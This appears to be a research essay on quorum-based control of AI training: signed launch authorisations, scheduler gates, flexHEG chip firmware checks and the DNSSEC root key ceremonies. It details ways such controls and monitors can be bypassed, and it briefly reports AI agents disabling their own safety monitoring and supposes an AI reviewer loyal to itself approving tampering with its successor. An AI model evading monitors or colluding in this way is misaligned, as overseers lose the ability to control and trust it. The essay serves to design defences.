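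By July 2025, NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle platform had adopted the specification, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). OpenSSF points out that the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it. The specification lets the deploying team confirm that it received the files the training team signed.

The signature, like the fingerprint of the weights that Forethought proposed, proves nothing about how the first team trained the model. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion on the project's issue tracker, ralphbean distinguishes the model signature from a provenance statement, which describes how the model was built, and from an inventory of the model's datasets and components.

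A provenance statement is only as reliable as the machine that wrote it. With ordinary software, a sceptic can often check the statement by rebuilding the program from its source and comparing hashes. But repeating a large training run would cost about as much as the original, and would usually produce different weights because the order of arithmetic varies slightly across thousands of chips. The company therefore has to approve the run before it starts and keep records during it.

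### What a launch authorisation has to contain

The keyholders would sign the hash of a short file, called the launch authorisation, that specifies everything that could change the outcome of the run. The file needs at least seven entries, and leaving out any one of them would let someone make a particular substitution.

| Entry | What it fixes | What someone could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code hash | The training program, its libraries and its settings, including the monitor | Run a program that skips the monitor |
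| Data manifest | The hash of every data file, and how often the run uses it | Add poisoned examples to the approved folder |
| Starting checkpoint | The exact weights from which training begins | Start from a model that already has a secret loyalty |
| Reward configuration | The grading program, any grading model and its instructions | Reward the model for favouring the chief executive |
| Compute limit | The maximum number of chip-hours | Turn an approved small test into a full-scale run |
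| Expiry | The date after which the job cannot start | Launch an approval from March in October, after the keyholders have learned of a fault |
| One-time number | A single launch | Run the job fifty times and keep whichever model suits them |

The starting checkpoint is probably the easiest entry to overlook. Suppose the keyholders approve a short round of safety training with good code and good data, but an insider points the job at a model he has tampered with. The tampering may well survive the training, and the resulting model will have come from a properly approved run.

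In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data as it attempts tasks, so nobody can hash that data in advance. The manifest can list the tasks and the programs that generate them, and the job can log the data as the model produces it. If another model grades the attempts, the authorisation has to include hashes of the grader's weights and written instructions, since changing one sentence of those instructions can change what the training rewards.

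The authorisation needs a one-time number, so that nobody can launch the job repeatedly, and an expiry date, so that an unused approval doesn't stay valid for years. The gate also has to keep a list of used numbers and a trustworthy clock. An administrator who restores an old backup of the list can use a number twice, and one who turns back the clock can revive an expired approval.

Large runs crash, and the company will want to resume them without collecting new signatures. The gate can allow this by signing each checkpoint as the job saves it. With *A* for the hash of the authorisation and *W* for the hash of the saved weights, the record is

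σ = Sign(*sk*, Hash(*W*, *A*))

where *sk* is the gate's own private key. The gate lets a job resume only from a checkpoint whose record contains the same *A*. When a new run starts from an older model, the gate checks that the older model has a valid record too. The records then form a chain from the released model back to the random numbers with which training began, and weights that someone brought in from elsewhere have no place in it.

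The chain is vulnerable when the training machine saves a checkpoint. The gate signs whatever file the machine gives it, so a person who controls the machine can swap the file just before the signature. To prevent this, the company would have to lock down its training machines as Google locks down its build system.

### Signing a policy instead of every job

People cannot sign every job at a large AI company. If a cluster ran 2,000 jobs a day and a keyholder spent five minutes reading each one, the reading would take about 167 hours a day. The code behind the jobs also changes constantly, and AI agents already write most of it at Anthropic. Keyholders who had to review every job would soon sign without reading, or write a script to sign for them.

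The alternative is for the quorum to sign a policy and for machines to check every job against it. Google's system already works this way, although its policies need only ordinary code review. A policy for training might contain rules like these:

- All code comes from the main repository and has passed a named set of automated checks.
- All data comes from listed sources.
- Every reinforcement learning job runs with the approved monitor.
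- Jobs under 10,000 chip-hours can start on a machine's approval. Larger ones need a quorum.
- Any change to the policy or the gate needs a quorum.

For small jobs, software would fill in the seven entries, check them and sign. The keyholders would read perhaps a few policy changes a month and a handful of large runs, few enough to read properly. They would still depend on an accurate display of what they were signing, and intruders have obtained valid signatures by showing signers false information.

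A policy leaves gaps that a signature on each job would not. An engineer could keep every job under the limit by splitting a run of 100,000 chip-hours into eleven jobs, each just over 9,000 chip-hours and starting from the previous job's checkpoint. The gate can prevent this by using the chain of records to add up all the training since the last checkpoint that a quorum approved.

If the automated checks include an AI reviewer, anyone who can alter its weights or instructions can decide what code passes. A reviewer with a secret loyalty could also approve tampering with its own successor. The policy should therefore identify the reviewer and its instructions by hash, and replacing either should require the quorum's approval.

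Old policies are another risk, because their signatures remain valid. Each policy needs a version number, and the gate has to reject any policy with a number lower than the current one. The gate should also recheck running jobs. Google's daily check only notifies the owners of a job that no longer complies. A training gate would do better to halt the job, because a training run can last for months and its owner may be the person who wants it to continue.

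### What AI companies have published

No public account shows a director or an outsider holding a key that controls training at any AI company. The rules companies have published mostly require a second employee and mostly concern theft of the weights.

The most detailed description of controls on model weights and code is in a May 2025 report by Anthropic on its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections it adopted for its more capable models. An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. In code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, whoever submits a change must sign it cryptographically, and some changes need additional reviews. Claude helps review routine changes.

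The standard does not cover threats from "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have standing access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. A chief executive who could request access would fit that definition. The report also lists "reducing exceptions and bypasses" to Anthropic's controls as remaining work.

Anthropic has since turned more of its attention to training. The October 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) aims for central records of all the company's critical AI development by January 2027, and for AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. One stated purpose is to ensure that nobody has manipulated the training of its models. Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights because, according to its *Previous goals*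 (2026), sophisticated attackers might one day modify a model after training. These measures could expose tampering, but people would still have to act on the findings, and the roadmap does not give anyone outside management a veto over a training job.

The same documents describe an ordinary decision to retire a training control. Anthropic ran an oversight process that checked whether a sample of its post-training data and rewards agreed with Claude's constitution. The process found only problems that existing reviews were already catching, if any, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later re-run flagged nothing. The reason for stopping was sensible and Anthropic published it, but as far as the documents show, the decision needed no outside approval. If a split key had protected this control, the company would have had to persuade a quorum of keyholders first.

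Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, is the closest thing to an outside keyholder. According to the version history of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in April 2026 the trust gained the right to receive regular briefings, request external reviews of the company's risk reports, and approve the choice of reviewers. These powers let the trust find out about a problem and press the board, but none of them requires the trust's signature before a job can run on the cluster.

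Both Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their internal rules in 2026. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic kept some high-risk reinforcement learning environments paused until staff could review them manually. It is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which is a different problem from an executive doing so on purpose. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised tighter access to weights and clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It also now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all reinforcement learning that involves tools and its more capable models. A gate could enforce that rule by refusing any such job that lacks the monitor. OpenAI did not say in the post whether it has such a gate or who can grant an exception.

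*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) goes further than current practice by recommending a board of technical experts with binding authority to approve or reject the training of new models. The board would oversee a hypothetical project controlled by the US government and would get its authority from Congress. A private company's board could adopt a similar rule, but the chief executive could ignore it more easily if the cluster did not enforce it.

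### How an insider got round review at xAI

In 2025, xAI had two public failures of the kind that these internal rules are supposed to prevent. Both involved the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, a small text file of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Editing a system prompt, like training, changes how the model behaves for everyone.

In February, an instruction was added to Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's owner, spreads misinformation. Users, who could read the prompt, noticed the instruction. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). xAI reversed the change.

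In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification, made at about 3:15 a.m. according to the statement VentureBeat reproduced. This time the company had a review process for prompt changes, but it said the process "was circumvented" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). xAI promised additional checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and said it would publish its prompts. It was also setting up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

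In both cases the live system accepted a prompt that nobody else had properly approved. A gate that compared the prompt's hash with a list of signed approvals would have rejected both changes, unless the person responsible could also edit the gate or use a break-glass route. xAI did not explain how the person bypassed the review in May, so it is unclear whether the company had such a gate.

A third change, in July, was official. xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and users accused the chatbot of tilting to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). Requiring a second employee's signature would have made no difference, because management could have supplied one. Only a quorum that included people outside management's control could have blocked the change, and those people might well have considered it the company's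 own business.

### Who controls the scheduler

A gate of this kind is usually a program attached to the cluster's scheduler. On Kubernetes, a widely used open-source scheduler, the program is called an admission controller, and it checks each job before the job starts. An administrator with full rights can remove the controller with a single command, after which jobs start unchecked. The administrator can also log in to the machines and start the training program by hand, so a chief executive may need only that one person's cooperation to bypass the gate.

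The administrator may be an AI agent. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Requiring a quorum to change the gate is only a partial remedy, because someone still has to install and repair the machines, and anyone who can reinstall a machine's software can leave the gate out. Google says it protects its own enforcement systems with strict automated requirements and additional manual controls, but gives no details.

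A stronger remedy is to make the gate supply something the job needs, as Google's does when it issues certificates. An AI company could encrypt its weights and private data and keep the decryption key in a hardware security module that releases it only to jobs with a valid authorisation. The outside keyholders would have to control the module's administrator cards. An administrator who removed the gate could then use the chips but could not decrypt the weights or data. Any model trained without the gate would also lack a signed record. An outside auditor could notice this before release, but perhaps not before the company had used the model internally.

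Encryption protects the company's existing models and data. It would not stop someone from training a new model from scratch on public text, or from using weights copied while a legitimate job had them decrypted. To prevent this, the chips would have to run only authorised work, as some researchers have proposed.

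## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: approval by several parties inside AI chips

The most detailed published design for chips of this kind appears in a three-part report from April 2025 on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), focuses on rival governments that might want to hold one another to an agreement about AI without revealing their models. A quorum of states could control what the chips are allowed to do. In principle, the keyholders could instead be a company's directors, safety staff and outside auditors.

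### What goes inside the casing

The design adds a second, smaller computer, called the guarantee processor, to each AI chip. It checks the chip's work against a set of rules and can stop the chip. The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, the built-in program that runs it.

A secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip and the guarantee processor. Depending on the version, it either shows inspectors that someone has opened it, or responds to tampering by erasing the secret keys inside and permanently disabling the chip. In the strongest version, an interlock places the guarantee processor on the only path for data and instructions to reach the AI chip, so the owner cannot give the chip work that bypasses the processor.

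Unlike a software gate, the guarantee processor can't be deleted by an administrator, and it accepts new firmware only if the right people have signed it. A *flex HEGs memo* (2024) had already suggested multisignature for these updates.

### The update check, line by line

The second part of the report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* by Petrie and Aarne (2025), gives the check as about twenty lines of pseudocode. It has four inputs: the new firmware file, a list of signatures labelled with the signers' names, a list of authorised keyholders with their public keys, and the number k. The guarantee processor then does the following:

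1. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the firmware file.
2. It starts an empty list of valid signers.
3. It takes the first signature and skips it if the name on it is not an authorised keyholder's.
4. It also skips the signature if that name is already on the list of valid signers, so that nobody counts twice.
5. It runs the verification formula on the hash and the signature, using that keyholder's public key. If the result is true, it adds the name to the list.
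6. If the list now has k names, it accepts the firmware and stops.
7. Otherwise it goes on to the next signature. If it runs out of signatures, it rejects the firmware.

Suppose someone at the earlier company with the 3-of-5 rule submits new firmware with five signatures: two from the chief executive, one from the head of infrastructure, one from the head of safety, and one that the independent director made for an earlier draft. The chief executive's two signatures count as one. The head of infrastructure's signature does not count because that person is not a keyholder, and the director's fails because the earlier draft had a different hash. The processor rejects the file because only two valid signers remain, the chief executive and the head of safety.

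Step 4 compares names, not keys. If the same public key is listed under two names, one person counts as two, so someone has to look for duplicate keys when the company sets up the list. Step 4 also keeps no record of refusals. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves someone approved an update, but proving that someone did not approve it would probably take evidence from every device that contains their key.

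The keyholders sign only the hash of the firmware file, so their signatures do not fix which chips the update is for, which version it replaces or when it expires unless the file itself contains those details. A keyholder also cannot learn the file's rules from its hash. To check them, she or someone she trusts has to read the source code, build the firmware from it and compare its hash with the one she is asked to sign. This should be practical for a small program whose source code is public, as Petrie and Aarne intend.

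### Old firmware and ignored updates

Suppose version 7 of the firmware has a flaw that lets a training job run without its monitor, and the keyholders approve version 8 to fix it. A chief executive who wants to avoid the monitor could have her staff reinstall version 7, or she could decline to install version 8.

Rollback protection deals with the first. It works like the version numbers on signed policies, with the minimum version stored in chip memory that can only count up. The pseudocode doesn't check the version against this minimum, so the designer has to add that check.

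To limit how long anyone can keep running old firmware, Petrie and Aarne propose operating licences, short signed messages that the chip needs at regular intervals. Each licence states a minimum firmware version. The guarantee processor stops the chip if the latest licence has expired or the firmware is older than that licence allows. If licences last three months and the next one requires version 8, the chief executive can keep running version 7 for at most three months. Shorter licences would shorten that period but make more work for everyone. The licences can arrive by any route, so even chips with no internet connection can use them.

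Petrie and colleagues consider licence expiry the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because the owner controls every cable into the building and can block a simple command to stop. If she blocks a licence, she only shuts her own chips down sooner. Expiry depends on a clock inside the enclosure that the owner cannot turn back.

### Changing the rules and keeping them

The third part of the report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* by Aarne and Petrie (2025), suggests a basic scheme for a small group of keyholders, which the paper calls approvers:

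- Every keyholder must sign a change to the rules.
- Each version of the rules expires after a period written into it, such as three months. The chips then lock until someone installs a new version.
- A smaller number of keyholders, such as a majority, can extend the current version.

Because every keyholder has to sign, no faction can write rules that serve only itself. But the keyholder most comfortable with risk decides how strict the rules can become. In a company, that may well be the chief executive, who could veto every new restriction.

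It would help if tightening a rule took fewer signatures than loosening it. Software cannot generally determine which of two programs is stricter, but it can compare numbers. Petrie and Aarne suggest a lower threshold for changing a setting within a fixed range. Two keyholders might then be able to lower the maximum size of a training job, while raising it would take all five.

The third rule, on extensions, is meant to prevent hostage-taking. Without it, every three months any keyholder could shut down all the chips by refusing to sign, and could demand almost anything in return for a signature. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state that has secretly bypassed the mechanism on its own chips and then refuses to sign in order to stop everyone else's.

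In a company, an auditor could do this in a dispute over fees, and so could the chief executive if she holds a key. She could refuse to renew the existing rules and offer to sign only a version without the monitor. As the deadline approached, the other keyholders would have to accept her version or let the cluster go idle.

If a majority can extend the old rules, her refusal achieves nothing. But extensions also allow two versions to be in force at once. Suppose all five keyholders sign version 8, and three of them then secretly sign an extension of version 7 for some of the chips. Those chips receive a valid extension and cannot detect that version 8 exists.

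Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies, each with limits. The first is to require more signatures for an extension. This makes secret extensions harder but hostage-taking easier. If an extension takes m of n signatures, then n − m + 1 keyholders can force a shutdown by refusing to sign anything. With five keyholders:

| Signatures needed to extend | Keyholders needed for a secret extension | Keyholders needed to force a shutdown |
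|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring three signatures would let the chief executive and the heads of safety and security in the example company keep extending a flawed version for as long as they liked, though three otherwise looks like a fair compromise. If at least one of the three signers had to be the director or the auditor, the insiders could no longer do this alone. The director and the auditor could then stop the cluster if both refused to sign, but neither could stop it alone.

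The second remedy is for each chip to report, under its own signature, which version it is running. Chips that the owner describes as lost in transit would not report, though they might be running in another building. The third is to keep each keyholder's private key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. A keyholder who had signed version 8 could no longer extend version 7. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this to further research.

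They also consider letting each keyholder keep a veto, so that AI development continues only while all of them agree. They think this would be more feasible if research ran on separate chips from those that serve users. That separation would also help a company considerably. If the rules lapsed and cut off paying customers, the keyholders would be under enormous pressure to sign something within hours, whereas a lapse that only paused training would give them time to argue.

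### Updates that change the keyholders

An update can also change the list of keyholders or the number k. The company needs this because people leave, but it is the most sensitive kind of update. Keyholders who approve a bad rule can correct it in the next version, but if they approve a bad list, they may no longer have a vote on that version.

Suppose that, under a plain 3-of-5 rule, three keyholders sign version 9, which the chief executive has described as a bug fix for false alarms. It does fix the false alarms, but it also replaces the list of five names with hers alone and sets k, the number of signatures required, to 1. Version 9 passes the check because all three signatures are genuine. She then signs version 10, which removes the monitor, and it passes with only her own genuine signature.

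Petrie and Aarne allow for different thresholds for different kinds of update, so a company could require all five signatures to change the list. However, the code that distinguishes between kinds of update is itself part of the firmware. If three signatures are enough to replace that code, three people can remove the five-signature rule and then change the list. Replacing the code therefore has to require all five signatures too.

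Petrie and colleagues think that making some rules permanent, by restricting the content of future updates, is probably not feasible in early versions. It would require a precise language for describing what later rules may contain, and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can update, even to fix a mistake.

A company could more easily require two rounds of signatures, thirty days apart, to change keyholders. Keyholders who had been misled would have a month to find out. A right to cancel the change during that month would be a weaker safeguard, because the chief executive's staff could keep the cancellation from reaching the chips.

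The quorum's security may also depend on another key. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, warns that anyone with the chip manufacturer's signing key could make altered firmware look genuine. If the guarantee processor relies on that key at startup, the manufacturer can replace the code that counts the five signatures. A company that designs its own AI chips, as Google does, might hold that key itself.

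### When the company owns the building and the chips

Unlike a state, the head of safety can be dismissed, so a chief executive can appoint a replacement who will sign. The hardware does not prevent this.

The executive also controls the building. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that chip security has mostly protected users from attackers, while here the user may be the attacker. It distinguishes between owners who would spend little on an attack, those who would spend a lot but want to avoid being caught, and those who don't care about being caught. An executive who has to keep her board, staff and investors on her side probably belongs in the second group. Tamper-evident seals might deter her if someone she doesn't control inspects them. Physical attacks on secure hardware remain possible, and Petrie and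 Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

The quorum also covers only the chips that have the mechanism. An agreement between states would need a register of powerful chips everywhere, but a company's scheme would cover only its own cluster, so the chief executive could rent ordinary chips elsewhere. As a partial solution, Petrie and colleagues again propose encrypting the weights, this time so that only other approved chips can decrypt them. The chief executive could still train a new model from scratch on ordinary chips, although the bill for a large run might be hard to hide from an attentive director.

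In other ways a company has an easier task than a group of states. Rival governments will not show each other their code, so flexHEG needs software that can check a training run without revealing it, and much of that software is still a research problem. A company can let its keyholders read the code. Petrie and colleagues mention that chips could be set to allow certain training runs only if the authorities have signed each one. The keyholders could sign a launch authorisation like the one described earlier, and the guarantee processor would compare the hashes in it with what the chip loads.

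The report also describes binding commitments, which seem to suit a company better than a treaty-style scheme. The owner voluntarily ties its chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, cannot undo this early, and can have the commitment verified by others. In January, a board could commit the cluster to run with monitors for a year, and a chief executive who changed her mind in March would have to wait until the following January to turn them off. If the company had promised to renew each commitment well before it ran out, a missed renewal would give outsiders some warning.

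### Offline licensing and pre-approved workloads

Petrie's 2024 paper describes a simpler scheme, offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has licensed clock cycles left. Each licence names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a set number of cycles. His example grants 10¹⁵, which would last just under six days on a chip that runs at two billion cycles a second. The chip checks the licence's signature, confirms that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and counts down the cycles. At zero it stops and looks for another licence.

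He suggests that each licence could require signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. O'Gara and colleagues list how several parties could issue licences as a question that still needs research. Intel already sells licences that unlock functions on some of its processors.

The licence limits how much a chip may compute but not what it computes, which is a problem for a company that wants to protect a training control. A job uses the same allowance with or without the monitor. The keyholders could withhold licences to block one job, but that would stop all training. An owner could also save up licences and keep computing after the keyholders had stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that the keyholders require evidence that the chips have used their old licences before issuing new ones.

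With pre-approved workloads, by contrast, the authorities sign one specific piece of work, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards, and the chips will always allow it, even after every other permission has expired. A company could use this to keep serving customers while its keyholders argued about training. However, the approval cannot be revoked, and Petrie and colleagues warn that people may not discover how dangerous a model is until long after its release.

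### How much of the hardware exists

Chips already on sale have some of the necessary features. According to the Nvidia document that Petrie quotes, the company's H100 chip has rollback protection and checks that its firmware is authentic before starting. In effect, this is a 1-of-1 approval rule, with the manufacturer as the only keyholder.

The rest is mostly still a proposal. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari reviewed twenty hardware mechanisms and put on-chip metering, the group that includes flexHEG, in the category "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power consumption, but this is far from a chip that requires a quorum's approval. Ansari also criticises the guarantee processor as a single point of failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest using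 several processors from different manufacturers and comparing their outputs, which would help against a faulty or compromised processor but not against a bad list of keyholders.

Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that if chipmakers build it in, protected chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Adding parts to existing machines could take only two to four years if the integration turns out to be easy.

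Legislation is unlikely to fill the gap soon. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version that lets the government choose the mechanism, with site audits among the options. It also says that negotiators are considering the bill as part of the annual defence bill, whose final text is due in December. Nvidia representatives privately told a congressman that the company could build the location tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But location tracking does not control what a chip trains, and the bill states that it does not require a kill switch, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out. The requirement Rehman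 quotes also applies only to chips abroad, so it would not cover a cluster in the United States.

A company that doesn't want to wait for new chips could monitor its data cables instead. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor can later pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them. If the company had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 demands would expose it with 96% probability. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The system would need guards or cameras to ensure that no other cable left the building, and the auditor would get evidence of an unapproved training run only after the run had begun.

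## The key ceremonies of the internet's root zone

The internet's naming system has depended on a quorum since 2010, while AI chips that require one are still only a proposal. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into the address of a computer. A program called a resolver, which an internet provider usually runs, starts with the root zone, a file that lists where to find .com, .edu and the other top-level domains. With DNSSEC, the security extension to the DNS, each level signs the keys of the level below, so the resolver can check that nobody has altered the answers. There is no level above the root to sign its key, so resolver operators install the root's public key in advance, and their resolvers accept whatever the matching private key has signed.

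The root key signs only other keys. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, uses it about four times a year to sign the working keys with which Verisign, an American company, signs the root zone itself. Anyone who controlled the root key could sign a false working key and, by intercepting traffic, send people to fake versions of real websites. Resolvers all over the world trust the same key, so a single company or government that controlled it could do this everywhere. ICANN spreads the roles in its key ceremonies among many people and places to make collusion harder, according to its *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020).

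### A ceremony in order

Kim Davies runs IANA, the part of ICANN that looks after the key. Davies (2020), in *Managing the trust anchor of the DNS against adversity*, describes two guarded sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, which normally take turns. Each has its own hardware security modules (HSMs) and its own seven outside keyholders, known as crypto officers, who come from the internet community in many countries. A ceremony runs roughly like this:

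1. Verisign sends a request containing the working keys for the next quarter. Staff carry it to the signing computer on a flash drive, because that computer has no network connection.
2. A manager who is not on site grants access to the ceremony room.
3. The ceremony administrator and an internal witness together open an inner room that contains two safes.
4. One member of staff opens the safe that holds the HSMs, and another opens the safe that holds the officers' deposit boxes.
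5. Each officer opens a box and takes out a smart card. The box needs two keys, the officer's and the administrator's, as Eklund Löwinder (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, a mailing-list thread, explained.
6. Any three of the seven cards activate the HSM.
7. Verisign's representative confirms the hash of the request, and the HSM signs the working keys.
8. Staff return everything to the safes in tamper-evident bags.

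Everyone follows a published script that lists each step, and staff write up any departure from it as an exception. An outside firm audits the process. IANA streams the ceremony live and later posts the camera footage, software and logs. Members of the public can apply to attend. A witness to the 23rd ceremony wrote on the Internet Society's website that he had checked the safe and bags, had seen no sign of tampering, and was not worried by the two exceptions.

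A separate group of seven outsiders holds recovery cards for restoring the key from a backup. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires five of the seven for a recovery. Three crypto officers can activate a working HSM in the room, but they cannot rebuild the key by themselves, as participants confirmed in a discussion begun by Richardson (2020).

A crypto officer takes home only a metal key, and the card it protects stays in ICANN's safe in ICANN's building. Davies says the design is mainly meant to prevent *undetected* access, because ICANN can replace the root key if it learns that someone has reached it.

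### What certificate authorities have to do

Certificate authorities, the companies whose certificates let a browser confirm that it has reached the real website, also have root keys. Their rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, which they run jointly with the browser makers. An authority must create its root key in a physically secure place, inside a cryptographic module, with several trusted people sharing control so that nobody can act alone. It must also prepare and follow a script. Either a qualified auditor watches or the authority records the whole process on video, and the auditor then reports on whether the authority followed the script.

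These rules are much less demanding than ICANN's practice. Everyone who holds a share of the key can work for the same company, and the company need not publish the recording. An AI company that copied these rules would have good evidence that nobody stole its key on the day it was made, but its chief executive could still replace every keyholder.

### The safe that would not open

On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff in El Segundo were replacing the locks on both safes because the manufacturer was retiring that model. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), a first-hand account by one of the crypto officers, says that the first replacement went smoothly. The second safe, which held the HSMs, would not open. The lock indicated that the combination was correct, but the bolt did not move.

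Staff could not see inside the safe to find out what had broken, and both the lock and the safe had anti-tampering features that a mistake might trigger. The next day IANA announced the failure in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), briefed the officers on the repair and mentioned the Culpeper site as a fallback. A locksmith then drilled into the lock for about 20 hours over two days. IANA staff guarded the room in shifts, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020).

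Officers normally travel in for the ceremony and one spare day. Three, exactly the number needed, could stay longer, and they held the ceremony on the evening of Saturday 15 February. If one had gone home, ICANN would have had to move the work to Culpeper or call everyone back later.

The drilling got staff to the HSMs but not to the cards, so they still needed the officers. But it showed that a locksmith with the manufacturer's instructions could get into one of the safes in two days. The deposit boxes could be drilled too, and Davies mentions that ICANN had already drilled out those of two officers who had resigned.

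### The ceremony without the keyholders

ICANN had scheduled the next ceremony for 23 April in Culpeper. By March, some officers had withdrawn, some could not get flights, and employers and governments were restricting travel. The existing signatures would expire in July. After that, resolvers that check signatures would start rejecting the root zone, and much of the internet would stop working for their users.

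ICANN's staff ranked four options, each with a rule for moving on to the next:

| Option | Plan | Who could move to the next option |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hold the normal ceremony with at least three officers | The head of IANA, if he was not confident it could go ahead |
| B | Use the three Culpeper officers who lived in the United States, on another date | ICANN's chief executive, if he was not confident of it or it could not happen by 8 May |
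| C | Hold a ceremony in El Segundo with only local staff in the room | ICANN's board, if it could not happen by 19 June |
| D | Stop signing the root zone and ask resolver operators everywhere to turn off checking | |

They also considered changing the date and replacing officers who could not travel. Option D was almost out of the question because ICANN could not reach every operator and expected widespread outages. Staff therefore prepared for option C.

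Staff needed three officers' cards for that. On 26 March, Davies told a mailing list of DNS operators that staff would either have officers send in the keys to the boxes holding their cards or drill the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) replied that taking out the cards without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. When Davies asked what specifically worried him, Myasoedov answered that staff could already perform any operation without the officers in the room. He thought the officers' presence was the only source of confidence in the system.

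Davies (2020) disagreed in the same thread. He hoped that people's trust also rested on the audits, the published footage and anyone's ability to watch. Lansing (2020) thought the problem was mostly perception, and that drilling might be the most practical choice, though he would rather avoid it.

The best objection was that staff could misuse the keys after the ceremony. In a message quoted by Harold (2020), Warren Kumari wrote that even if everyone watched the drilling and agreed that the ceremony had gone perfectly, the staff would still have a "pile-o-keys" once the cameras were off. They could put numbered seals on the locks, but the same people would hold the keys and sign the seals. Kumari did not suspect IANA of planning anything. Kisteleki (2020) concluded that nobody could prove that nothing bad had happened afterwards, and joked that the officer's key was, in effect, "optional".

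ICANN chose to have the keys mailed. Four of the seven El Segundo officers, one more than the quorum required, wrapped their keys in opaque material, sealed them in tamper-evident bags and sent each to a different ICANN employee in Los Angeles. The employees left the bags sealed until the ceremony so that each officer could see on the video that the key had arrived untouched. This avoided the appearance of a break-in and let the officers give their consent, but ICANN employees held all four keys for a few weeks.

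On 23 April, seven staff members held the ceremony. The officers and auditor watched remotely, and the officers could interrupt over a private video call, according to *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020). The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so that nobody would have to meet again before February 2021. ICANN kept the extra signatures and released them to Verisign one quarter at a time.

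Davies acknowledged that those extra signatures had a drawback. Normally a quorum has to meet every three months, and an officer who has become worried can refuse to take part. In April 2020 the officers gave up the chance to refuse for the rest of the year. A training gate has the same problem if its keyholders approve a long series of jobs in advance to avoid meetings.

### What ICANN restored and what it kept

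IANA planned to courier the four keys back to their owners after the ceremony. In-person ceremonies with the officers resumed in 2022, according to slides on the NOG.FI website. Filip, who became a crypto officer that May, writes that ICANN reissued officers' cards at the same ceremony.

In 2020, Davies discussed possible bigger changes: more sites (perhaps outside the United States), a standby root key kept elsewhere, and less dependence on flying people around the world. Each had drawbacks. For example, a third site would be one more place to attack and would leave each site unattended for longer. The ceremonies of 2025 and 2026 still followed the old pattern, with two American sites and officers who serve for years until ICANN replaces them.

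ICANN also kept its power to hold a ceremony without the officers. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), the Policy Management Authority decides when an incident justifies the disaster recovery procedure. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Termination Plan* (2025) says this body consists of representatives of ICANN and its IANA affiliate.

### What restrained the staff

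The outside keyholders did not have a veto in 2020. An officer who disapproved could have refused to send a key, but staff could have had a locksmith drill the box open. If every officer had refused, the drilling would have taken longer and ICANN would have faced more disruption.

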